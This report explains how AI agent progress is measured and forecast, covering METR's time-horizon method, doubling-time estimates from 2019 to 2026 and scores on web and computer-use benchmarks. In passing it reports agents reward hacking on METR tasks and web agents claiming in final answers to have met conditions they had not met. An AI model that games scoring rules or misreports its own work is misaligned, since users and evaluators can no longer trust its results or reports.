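# Will AI agents keep improving on a predictable trend, in software work and on the web?

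## What is being forecast and how it is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by using tools in a loop. It takes an action, reads the result and acts again, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and loop is called its scaffold. To fix a bug in the input files of a physics simulation, for example, an agent opens the files, changes a suspect setting, runs the simulation, reads the output and tries again if the error remains. A web agent works on websites, which it reads and operates through a browser. To find the cheapest refundable flight to Lisbon, it opens a booking site, fills in the form, sorts the results, and goes back a page if the small print shows that the cheapest fare is not refundable.

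Since 2019, the length of the software tasks that agents can finish has grown roughly exponentially, from tasks that take a person a couple of seconds to tasks that take many hours. Forecasters extend that curve to estimate when agents will do work that takes people weeks or months. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that large bets on AI infrastructure depend on how fast AI is advancing, and that the curve helped start the campaign to slow AI development.

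### Why percentages extrapolate badly

Researchers usually compare AI systems using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and usually report the result as a percentage. Because the score can't exceed 100%, one that rises from 20% to 60% in a year can rise that much only once more, however fast the models improve. Its rise may slow well before 100% because the last few tasks are far harder than the rest, or broken. Once models solve nearly all the tasks, the benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer separates strong models from one another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is a short period of data for projecting a decade ahead.

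Each benchmark also has its own scale. In Epoch AI's records, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, scored 78% on a set of mock math competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. A ten-point gain on one of these tests is a different amount of progress from a ten-point gain on the other, and the percentages alone are not enough to convert between them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to work out that rate. Epoch AI estimates a single score for each model from results on 41 benchmarks, using a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. When the same models have been tested on two benchmarks, their scores show which is harder. Enough of these overlaps link an easy old benchmark to a hard new one, even if no model was tested on both. A model gets a higher ECI by doing better on harder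 benchmarks. On this scale, model capabilities have risen in a straight line over time, although the method doesn't use dates.

The ECI has no unit. GPT-5 mini at the setting above has an ECI of about 142, which means nothing on its own. To interpret it, Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark that converts an ECI into an expected score. The result is still a percentage on a test, but most people want to know how much work an agent can do.

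### Human time

METR is a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rates each task's difficulty by its human time, meaning how long a skilled person takes to do it. This unit comes from outside the tests. The 170 tasks range from single steps that take one second to projects that take 30 hours. A multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds, and the simulation bug described above takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data files from one format to another, with the rules to be inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs about thirty times faster on a graphics processor takes eight hours. The tasks barely cover the web. Among the published examples,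 the closest to a web agent's work is a one-minute search for facts on Wikipedia.

METR first times people on the tasks. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number at about four attempts per task. The human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. If nobody attempted a task, or too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate instead, as it does for 29% of the 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an enlarged version of the original suite.

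The agent then attempts each task several times, because it can succeed in one run and fail in the next. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports six runs per task, each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. An automatic scorer marks each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, the pass mark represents human performance. Reviewers also check for reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task as intended. They rescore runs where they find it.

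### The curve and the horizon

The result, for each agent, is a scatter of points: a human time for every task and the share of runs that succeeded. Success becomes rarer as human time goes up. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs between 100% and zero, through the scatter:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\right)}$$

*t* is the human time of a task, and *p(t)* is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds at it. The fitted values of *h* and *b* are those that make the observed successes and failures as likely as possible. The slope *b* determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon, the human time of tasks at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. Because the formula uses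 logarithms, going from one-hour to two-hour tasks lowers the agent's odds of success by the same factor as going from ten-hour to twenty-hour tasks.

The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts an 80% success rate. That rate means odds of four to one, so *b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) must equal ln 4, or 1.386. For an agent with *h* = 10 hours and *b* = 0.6, dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31. The task must therefore be 2.31 halvings shorter than ten hours, a factor of about five, so the 80% horizon is about two hours. The rest of this agent's curve is as follows.

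| Human time of the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% |
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

A slope of 0.6 is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to values of *b* between roughly 0.5 and 0.7. (METR's published formula also works with natural logarithms, as in METR (2026), a note on modelling assumptions; on that convention the slope of the same curve is 0.87.)

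The table shows that success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. An agent with a ten-hour horizon still fails about one in eight of the tasks that take a person an hour. The same formula gives a 98% horizon of under seven minutes, but that figure is unreliable. In a note on limitations for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa explains that a two-parameter curve cannot fit its top and its middle separately, and that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, with hardly any faulty ones.

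Human time has no upper limit, but any set of tasks has a longest task, and a time horizon near that length is estimated from very few tasks. Time horizons can therefore saturate too. METR's page warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its Time Horizon 1.1 suite. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR added that these capabilities were becoming more difficult to measure. Unlike a percentage score, though, a time horizon keeps its meaning when the suite changes.

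### From horizons to dates

To find the trend, METR plots the time horizon of each frontier model (a model among the most capable at its release) against its release date. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the horizon by the same factor, and exponential growth appears as a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, the calendar time in which the frontier time horizon doubles. Kwa and colleagues put it at 207 days, or about seven months, for models from 2019 to early 2025. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates play no part in fitting the logistic curves, so METR found the exponential growth in the data rather than building it into the method.

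Extending the line turns it into a forecast. If the frontier horizon is *H*₀ at date *T*₀ and the doubling time is *D*, the horizon reaches a target *H* at

$$T = T_0 + D \,\log_2\left(\frac{H}{H_0}\right)$$

Suppose the frontier is ten hours and the target is 167 hours, which is about one month of full-time work. The target is 16.7 times the frontier, so reaching it takes just over four doublings. That would take about 28 months if the frontier doubles every seven months, or about 16 months if it doubles every four.

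Errors in the horizon have a limited effect on the forecast. If the true figure is five hours and not ten, the forecast slips by one doubling, or seven months. A tenfold error shifts it by 3.3 doublings, a little under two years. Errors in the doubling time matter more because their effect grows with the distance to the target, so Kwa holds that the slope of the long-run trend matters more than the horizon of any one model. The slope is also better measured. If a suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope doesn't change much.

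### What a ten-hour horizon does not mean

The ten hours are the time a person would need for the task, not the time the agent spends on it. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write piece by piece.

An agent's time horizon is not the longest task it can do, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* opens by describing it that way. Tasks that take people the same time differ a lot in how hard they are for AI. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times,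 not as a thousand-hour task, because many people or many copies of the agent could share them out.

The time horizon applies to the kind of work in the suite, not to jobs in general. The suite's tasks are self-contained, a program can score them, and most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In his January 2026 note, Kwa reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, which involves looking at a screen and clicking, and a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Many jobs also depend on dealing with other people and on results that no program can grade.

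METR bases its task times on skilled people who are new to the project, such as a recent hire or a freelancer, and who spend much of their time learning their way around it. When Kwa and colleagues had both outside contractors and regular maintainers fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and agents' performance was in line with the contractors' times. If that ratio held generally, someone who knows the code would finish a ten-hour task on METR's scale in between half an hour and two hours, and an employer who took "ten hours" to mean more than a day of an experienced employee's work would greatly overestimate the agent.

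### Direction, rate and date

People who call this trend predictable can mean different things. The weakest claim is only that next year's best agents will have longer horizons than this year's. That could be true whether growth speeds up, holds steady or slows sharply, so it is little help for planning.

A more specific claim, about the rate, is that the doubling time will stay within a stated range. The doubling time of past models is known fairly precisely. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the rate can still change. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast of the rate.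 In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run rate of a little under two doublings a year implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, allowed for some acceleration and guessed 24. Within weeks a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. The forecast was right that horizons would grow, but the rate it assumed appears to have been too slow, although the measurement is noisy.

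Forecasting when agents will reach a given ability requires the most information, because the date depends on both the rate of improvement and the shape of the curve far beyond the data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four different shapes fit the existing measurements equally well. The horizon reaches 125 years of human work between June 2031 and October 2033 if growth is steadily exponential, and between July 2028 and March 2032 if each doubling takes less time than the one before.

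The forecast date also depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. For the agent in the worked example, reaching month-long tasks at 80% success instead of 50% takes another 2.31 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that moves the date back by about 16 months, using the same data and the same straight line.

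## The record on software tasks, 2019 to 2026

METR has published three rounds of time-horizon measurements: the original study in March 2025, a larger suite in January 2026, and a set of longer tasks in November 2026. Horizons grew in every period for which METR has fitted a rate, and they have grown faster since 2023 or 2024 than before. The size of the speedup is less certain because it depends on which tasks are in the suite and which year the fit starts.

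### The study of March 2025

Kwa and colleagues took their 170 tasks from three sets. They wrote 66 for the study, called Software Atomic Actions, which are single steps in a developer's work that take a person one to 30 seconds. They needed tasks this short to measure models from before 2023. Another 97 tasks, which take one minute to 30 hours, came from a collection called HCAST. The last seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. The researchers estimate that a task has to take about an hour before it could be a worthwhile project on its own.

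People made more than 800 timed attempts at these tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the single-step tasks, but in 286 of 558 at the longer ones. ErnestScribbler estimated that counting people's failed attempts too would lengthen the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The researchers had no human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so they used their own estimates.

The study covered 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025 and four others close to the frontier, with about eight runs per task. The oldest was OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the researchers ran the closest models still available and plotted their results at the release dates of the originals. The curve before 2023 therefore depends on three models, two of which are substitutes.

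GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025 and included in the paper's revised text, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. That is almost twelve doublings in a little over six years. The 207-day doubling time comes from a line fitted to all the frontier models, not just the first and last, and has a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon grew at about the same rate, doubling every 204 days. METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date), but the exponential fitted the data much better than either.

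METR's estimate of the long-run doubling time has fallen slightly as it has added models. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) quotes 212 days from the study's earlier version. The revised version gives 207 days, and adding the models METR tested over the rest of 2025 lowers the estimate to 196. In the revised study, o3 lay above the trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), which Kwa and colleagues took as a sign that growth in 2024 and early 2025 may have been faster.

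How long a task took humans was a good guide to whether the models could do it, accounting for about four fifths of the variation in average success rates. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which reported these results, suggests this is because agents often seem to have the skill and knowledge for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

To see how agents had changed, Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs, 31 by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, while o1 did so in only two. But o1 gave up too early more often, in 16 failures against GPT-4's eight. The samples aren't strictly comparable, since o1 solved more of the tasks and its failures came on harder ones. Still, much of the early growth seems to have come from agents learning to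 recover from mistakes.

The researchers checked the doubling time in two ways. First, they dropped the single-step tasks and fitted the trend only to models from 2023 to 2025. The result agreed with the trend since 2019, although growth was about 20% faster. Second, they applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

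The 70-day figure is probably too short. The human times in SWE-bench Verified are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code, and they may be too low, especially for the easier problems. If so, the horizons for the older, weaker models are too short, which makes the trend line too steep. The trend is exponential on both sets of tasks, but the rates differ.

### Time Horizon 1.1

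By the end of 2025, the best models could complete most of the tasks in the suite. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or allowed reward hacking. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of the 31.

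METR also moved the tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To see whether the move alone would change the results, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, where o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes, compared with 78 in Inspect. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in Inspect, with a horizon of 164 minutes compared with 122 in Vivaria, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the new suite, o3's results were almost the same in both systems. METR concluded that the changes in its estimates came mainly from the new tasks and from chance variation between runs.

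METR remeasured 14 of the 33 models with earlier estimates. It did not remeasure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, partly because they would have needed a substantially different scaffold. The doubling time for the whole period therefore combines their old values with new ones for later models. Nguyen and Fithian have since reproduced METR's chart from its public data. The doubling times on the two suites are as follows, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

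| Models in the fit | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the 1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7 times |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The recent rates are faster on the new suite because it gives older models shorter horizons and newer models longer ones, which makes the post-2023 line steeper. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the November 2023 version's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from about two hours and 18 minutes to three hours and 34 minutes. But GPT-4 is near the middle of the line for the whole period, so the same changes mostly bend that line and have little effect on its average slope. METR found that the points fit a straight line slightly less well than before.

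The estimates of 165 and 131 days cover largely the same models, so the difference does not mean that progress sped up between the two publications. METR attributes it to the new tasks, which come from a slightly different range of difficulty and were chosen without a strict rule. Because the two suites share most of their tasks, the difference also shows how far a fairly modest change of tasks can move the estimated rate.

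### Readings in 2026

The table below lists METR's results on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite for some of the best-known models. The values for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 date from January 2026, before METR corrected an error in its curve fitting.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min | 3 to 10 min |
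| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 41 min | 58 min to 2 h 50 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 h 18 min to 66 h |

In February 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. On 3 March it lowered the estimate to about 12 hours after correcting a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that keeps the curve from taking extreme shapes. The corrected estimate is still more than double the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months before Opus 4.6.

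However, the interval matters more than the correction because it is so wide. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top of the interval is over 12 times the bottom, or more than three and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, that is more than a year of progress.

The range of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because the suite had few tasks that the model couldn't solve. Cotra reports that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. A different result on one or two of the other five could move the estimate by many hours.

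Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally but thinks the model's results on the long tasks show a real advance. By then, agents had also done some work well beyond the suite. Cotra's examples are a web browser, a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) and the conversion of a large game to a new platform, each of which would take one person weeks or months. The results had flaws. The jobs were also unusually well specified, so they don't show that agents could handle typical projects of that length.

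On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours. The task suite had been in use for just over three months. A measurement in that range is evidence that the model can do most of METR's tasks, but it is a poor basis for estimating how far the model was ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 or for recalculating the doubling time.

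The chart also has gaps. METR doesn't promise to test every leading model, and its list of recent models without a measured time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. A test takes at least one to two weeks, sometimes because the tasks need repair. The chart can therefore lag behind the most capable models.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's third round on 20 November 2026. The new suite, TH2, includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main results from a report in The Information, a technology news outlet. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the frontier horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (95% interval 2.1 to 4.9 months).

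The central estimate of the doubling time is about 110 days, with an interval of 64 to 149 days. The January estimates of 131 days for the trend since 2023 and 89 days for the trend since 2024 both fall inside that interval, while the long-run estimate of 196 days falls well outside it. Results on the new tasks therefore support the finding that growth is now faster than the average since 2019, but they don't show which of the two recent estimates is more accurate. Horizons would grow about fiftyfold in a year at the short end of the interval (2.1 months per doubling), and between fivefold and sixfold at the long end (4.9 months).

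"About a working week" is also a rough figure. As Faisal notes, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. A single attempt at a week-long task takes a professional a week, and nearly half the human attempts at the longer tasks in the original study failed, so proper timings would be slow and expensive. Nor is it safe to join the new figure to the old ones and calculate a rate from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to GPT-6 Astra's 40 or so in November. GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half when METR moved to a suite that kept most of the same tasks, and TH2 is a bigger change. (The same update tested models on work that calls for judgment and has no checkable answer, where they did much worse.)

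### Before and after 2023

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the starting year. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to three and a half minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, doubling about once every seven months. Then it almost stopped growing, at least for OpenAI's models. It was 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and about five minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024. Eighteen months after GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon 64 times as long, which is six doublings at roughly three months each.

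A line fitted from 2024 starts near the end of the flat stretch and follows the steep climb after it, which gives a doubling time of 89 days. A line fitted from 2023 includes the flat stretch and gives 131 days. The 131-day figure is safer to quote because it uses more models and has a published interval. The 89-day figure may describe current progress better, but any line that starts just before a climb will show fast growth.

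The strength of the evidence for a faster rate has depended on the task suite. On the original tasks, the confidence interval for the doubling time of models since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which includes the long-run figure of 196. On Time Horizon 1.1 it is 107 to 161 days, which excludes it. The November interval also excludes 196 days. If anything, the comparison understates the speedup, because the long-run average includes the fast years. The early data are the weakest part of the comparison, since they cover only three models and rely heavily on single-step tasks that take seconds.

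*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the January results, reaches a similar conclusion. It puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at METR's original seven-month doubling time. Tenfold growth implies a doubling time of 3.6 months, so the November figure is closer to this estimate than to the 89-day rate, which would mean seventeenfold growth.

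Evidence that doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans also suggests a speed-up, though only for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures of progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model's successful attempts. Epoch AI found no comparable speed-up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models work without external tools. But it had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

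## The record on websites and computer use

METR's software tasks rarely involve the web, so the evidence on web agents comes from other benchmarks. Scores on these have risen steeply since 2023, and agents have now passed the human score on WebArena and OSWorld, two of the most widely used. But most of these benchmarks give a percentage rather than a time horizon, and several have few unsolved tasks left, so it is hard to tell how fast web agents are improving.

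### How a web agent works

A web agent starts by reading the page. Its scaffold can give the model a screenshot, a text version of the document object model (DOM), or both. The DOM is the tree of headings, links, buttons and text boxes that a browser stores for each page.

The model then chooses an action, such as clicking, typing or scrolling. To click a button, it can name the button if it has the text, or it gives screen coordinates if it has only the image. The browser performs the action, the scaffold sends back the changed page, and the model checks whether the action worked and whether the task is finished.

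Early agents often clicked in the wrong place. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* quotes a finding from the paper that introduced OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. More than 75% of 550 sampled failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, although the agent had usually planned the right steps. Performance still depends heavily on how clearly the model sees the screen. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rose from 64.7% to 74.0% on a corrected version of OSWorld once it received screenshots at their original resolution.

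Agents also lose track of where they are. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran six web agents on live websites and examined their failures. Failed runs took more steps than successful ones, nearly twice as many for three of the agents, mostly because the agent repeated an action or ran into an unexpected pop-up. OpenAI's Operator, the best of the six, made 57.7% of its errors in filtering and sorting, such as overlooking a price limit or date range or entering the wrong one. Another 19.6% were navigation errors.

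The last source of error is stopping too soon. Some agents filled in a form but never pressed "Submit", and some claimed in their final answer to have met conditions they hadn't met. An agent fails a task if it misses one step, so long tasks give it more chances to fail.

Slowness is a smaller problem, but it makes some tasks impossible. The agent in *Building Browser Agents* (2025) took three to five seconds per action. It completed 45 of the 53 challenges in WebGames, a set of small browser tests on which people score 95.7%. Some of the eight it missed required faster reactions.

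### Scores from 2023 to 2026

WebArena has 812 tasks on a shop, a forum, a content management system, a map and a code-hosting site. Researchers run their own copies, so the sites stay the same from one test to the next. People solved 78.2% of a 179-task subset. In mid-2023 GPT-4 solved 14.9% of the full set, or 11.7% when told that some tasks might be impossible. Operator reached 58.1% in January 2025, and the agent in *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) reached 71.2% a year later. In May 2026, *cotomi Act* (2026) reported 75.7% on the full set and 80.4% on the subset that people had attempted, which is about four more tasks than people solved.

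OSWorld tests desktop work with a mouse and keyboard. People succeed at 72.4% of the tasks and take a median of about 112 seconds, according to Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*. The website Greverse lists scores of 14.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and 28.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. By May 2025, when Ho wrote, the best system had reached 42.5%. The benchmark's maintainers later released OSWorld-Verified, which has the same kind of tasks with known faults corrected, and they run the agents themselves under consistent settings. In OpenAI's own tests on OSWorld-Verified, GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, which is above the human score.

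Since then the scores have bunched together. A table by R&D World (2026), drawn from the companies' system cards and launch materials, gives 83.4% to 85.4% for four Anthropic models, with the older Claude Mythos Preview slightly ahead of its successor, Mythos 5. Yutori, a company that builds web agents, copies the official results in its *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). In August it listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% among models that used only the screen, and the best result by any method was 90.2%. The human score comes from the original OSWorld, so people might do better on the corrected tasks.

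Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web to test agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. Tasks that take a person up to five steps count as easy, and those that take 11 or more count as hard. In the researchers' first tests, which people graded, Operator solved 61.3%, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 solved 56.3%, and the other four agents solved about 30% each. OpenAI reported 92.8% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and in August an agent called Hark led the human-graded leaderboard with 97.7%, failing seven tasks. The *Online-Mind2Web* page from Steel.dev, a company that tracks agent benchmarks, lists no human score.

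BrowseComp is a narrower test of whether an agent can search persistently for answers that are hard to find online and combine what it finds. The agent doesn't have to fill in forms or operate a shop. GPT-5.2 scored 65.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 82.7%. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed four models from OpenAI and Anthropic between 87.4% and 91.5%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 88.0% working alone and 93.3% as a team of agents. OpenAI gives no human score alongside its results.

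| Benchmark | Kind of task | Early score | Latest score in 2026 | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Using copies of five kinds of website | 14.9% (GPT-4, 2023) | 75.7%; 80.4% on the human subset | 78.2% on the subset |
| OSWorld, later OSWorld-Verified | Desktop work by mouse and keyboard | 14.9% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024) | 86.0% by screen only; 90.2% by any method | 72.4% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Using 136 live websites | 61.3% (Operator, 2025) | 97.7% | None listed |
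| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 65.8% (GPT-5.2) | 91.5%; 93.3% for a team of agents | None given by OpenAI |

Online-Mind2Web is saturated, and OSWorld-Verified and BrowseComp are nearly so. WebArena nominally has more room for improvement, but the leading companies have mostly stopped using it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, includes none of the four in its table of results. For computer use, it reports results on OSWorld 2.1, a version of a newer and harder benchmark.

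The first release of that benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 long workflows. In one, the agent has to submit a reimbursement claim, and in another, it has to fill out an application for a student visa document. According to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* (2026), the best model in July, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the workflows in full, but it scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified. Steel.dev lists a later OSWorld 2.0 result of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, though Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading.

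Companies usually quote a partial score instead, which gives credit for the stages an agent completes. Fable 5.1's partial score in the same run was 77.9%. Partial scores have reached 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, with Claude Fable 5.2, but some of that rise may come from the change of version. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 72.6% in OpenAI's run on 2.0 and 79.5% in Anthropic's table for 2.1.

People don't score 100% on strict tests either. On *CAP* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks that span several websites, the best agent fully completed 8.0% of tasks and people completed 10.0%. People could do each step, but they typically overlooked one of the many requirements. An agent that beats the human score on such a test may only be more careful than the people tested.

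### METR's comparison across domains

In July 2025, METR tried to put web and computer use on the same scale as software by estimating time horizons from other people's benchmarks. It chose nine benchmarks that had public scores and some way to tell how long the tasks take people. Besides computer use and software, the study covers science questions, competition mathematics, competitive programming, video understanding, simulated robotics and Tesla's driver-assistance system.

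Most benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, so METR couldn't fit its usual curve, which needs results for tasks of different lengths. Where it did have results for single tasks or for difficulty bands, it estimated the horizon *h* and the slope *b* together. Where it had only one overall score, it set *b* to 0.6, about the average on its own software tasks, and looked for the horizon that would produce that score:

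$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-0.6\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t_i)\right)} = s$$

Here *tᵢ* is the human time of task *i*, *N* is the number of tasks and *s* is the agent's score. The left side is the average success rate that the curve predicts for the whole benchmark. It always rises with *h*, so only one value of *h* matches the agent's score. METR added a term for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests.

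To check the shortcut, METR applied it to its own software tasks, where it already knew the horizons. The shortcut's estimates were within a factor of two of the originals and usually within 25%. The shortcut is less accurate when the horizon is far from the length of a typical task in the benchmark, because the estimate then depends mostly on the assumed slope.

The human times come from different sources. For OSWorld, METR divided the length of recorded demonstrations by 0.7236, the human success rate, to allow for the attempts that fail before someone succeeds. For WebArena, it used recordings of people doing the tasks. Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 mathematics problems and based the times for competitive programming on how long similar problems had taken him while preparing for job interviews. For Tesla, METR used the average time between disengagements, when the driver takes over. If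 failures occur at a constant rate and are *k* minutes apart on average, the chance of getting through *t* minutes without one is exp(−*t*/*k*), which falls to one half at *t* = *k* ln 2, or about 0.69*k*.

Horizons for science questions, mathematics and programming were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. METR's own software tasks were in the middle of that group. The horizon for Tesla's system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

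Computer use was the outlier in METR's estimates. As of March 2025, METR put time horizons on OSWorld and WebArena at about 50 times shorter than in the other domains, though it also gives the gap as 40 to 100 times and as about 100 times. Horizons on these benchmarks were growing at a similar rate to those in the other domains. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind.

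METR suggests that clumsy mouse control is one reason for the gap. That would fit OSWorld, where agents work from images, but it is a poor explanation for WebArena, where they can read the page as text.

A time horizon was not meaningful on some benchmarks. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a horizon of over 1,000 minutes, which mainly shows that questions about longer videos aren't much harder. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling task length raised the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28.

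METR concluded that even domains where AI could replace people for only seconds or minutes might reach horizons of days to weeks within five years. But by METR's own account, OSWorld was nearly the only short-horizon domain in the study, so METR couldn't tell whether such domains generally catch up with the others or stall. METR also expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same domain, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on.

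### Log-odds and the scores since March 2025

The scores published since then can be made roughly comparable, but not by comparing percentages directly, because the same ten-point gain can mean very different reductions in failures. An agent that improves from 50% to 60% fails four tasks for every five it used to fail, while one that improves from 88% to 98% fails one for every six.

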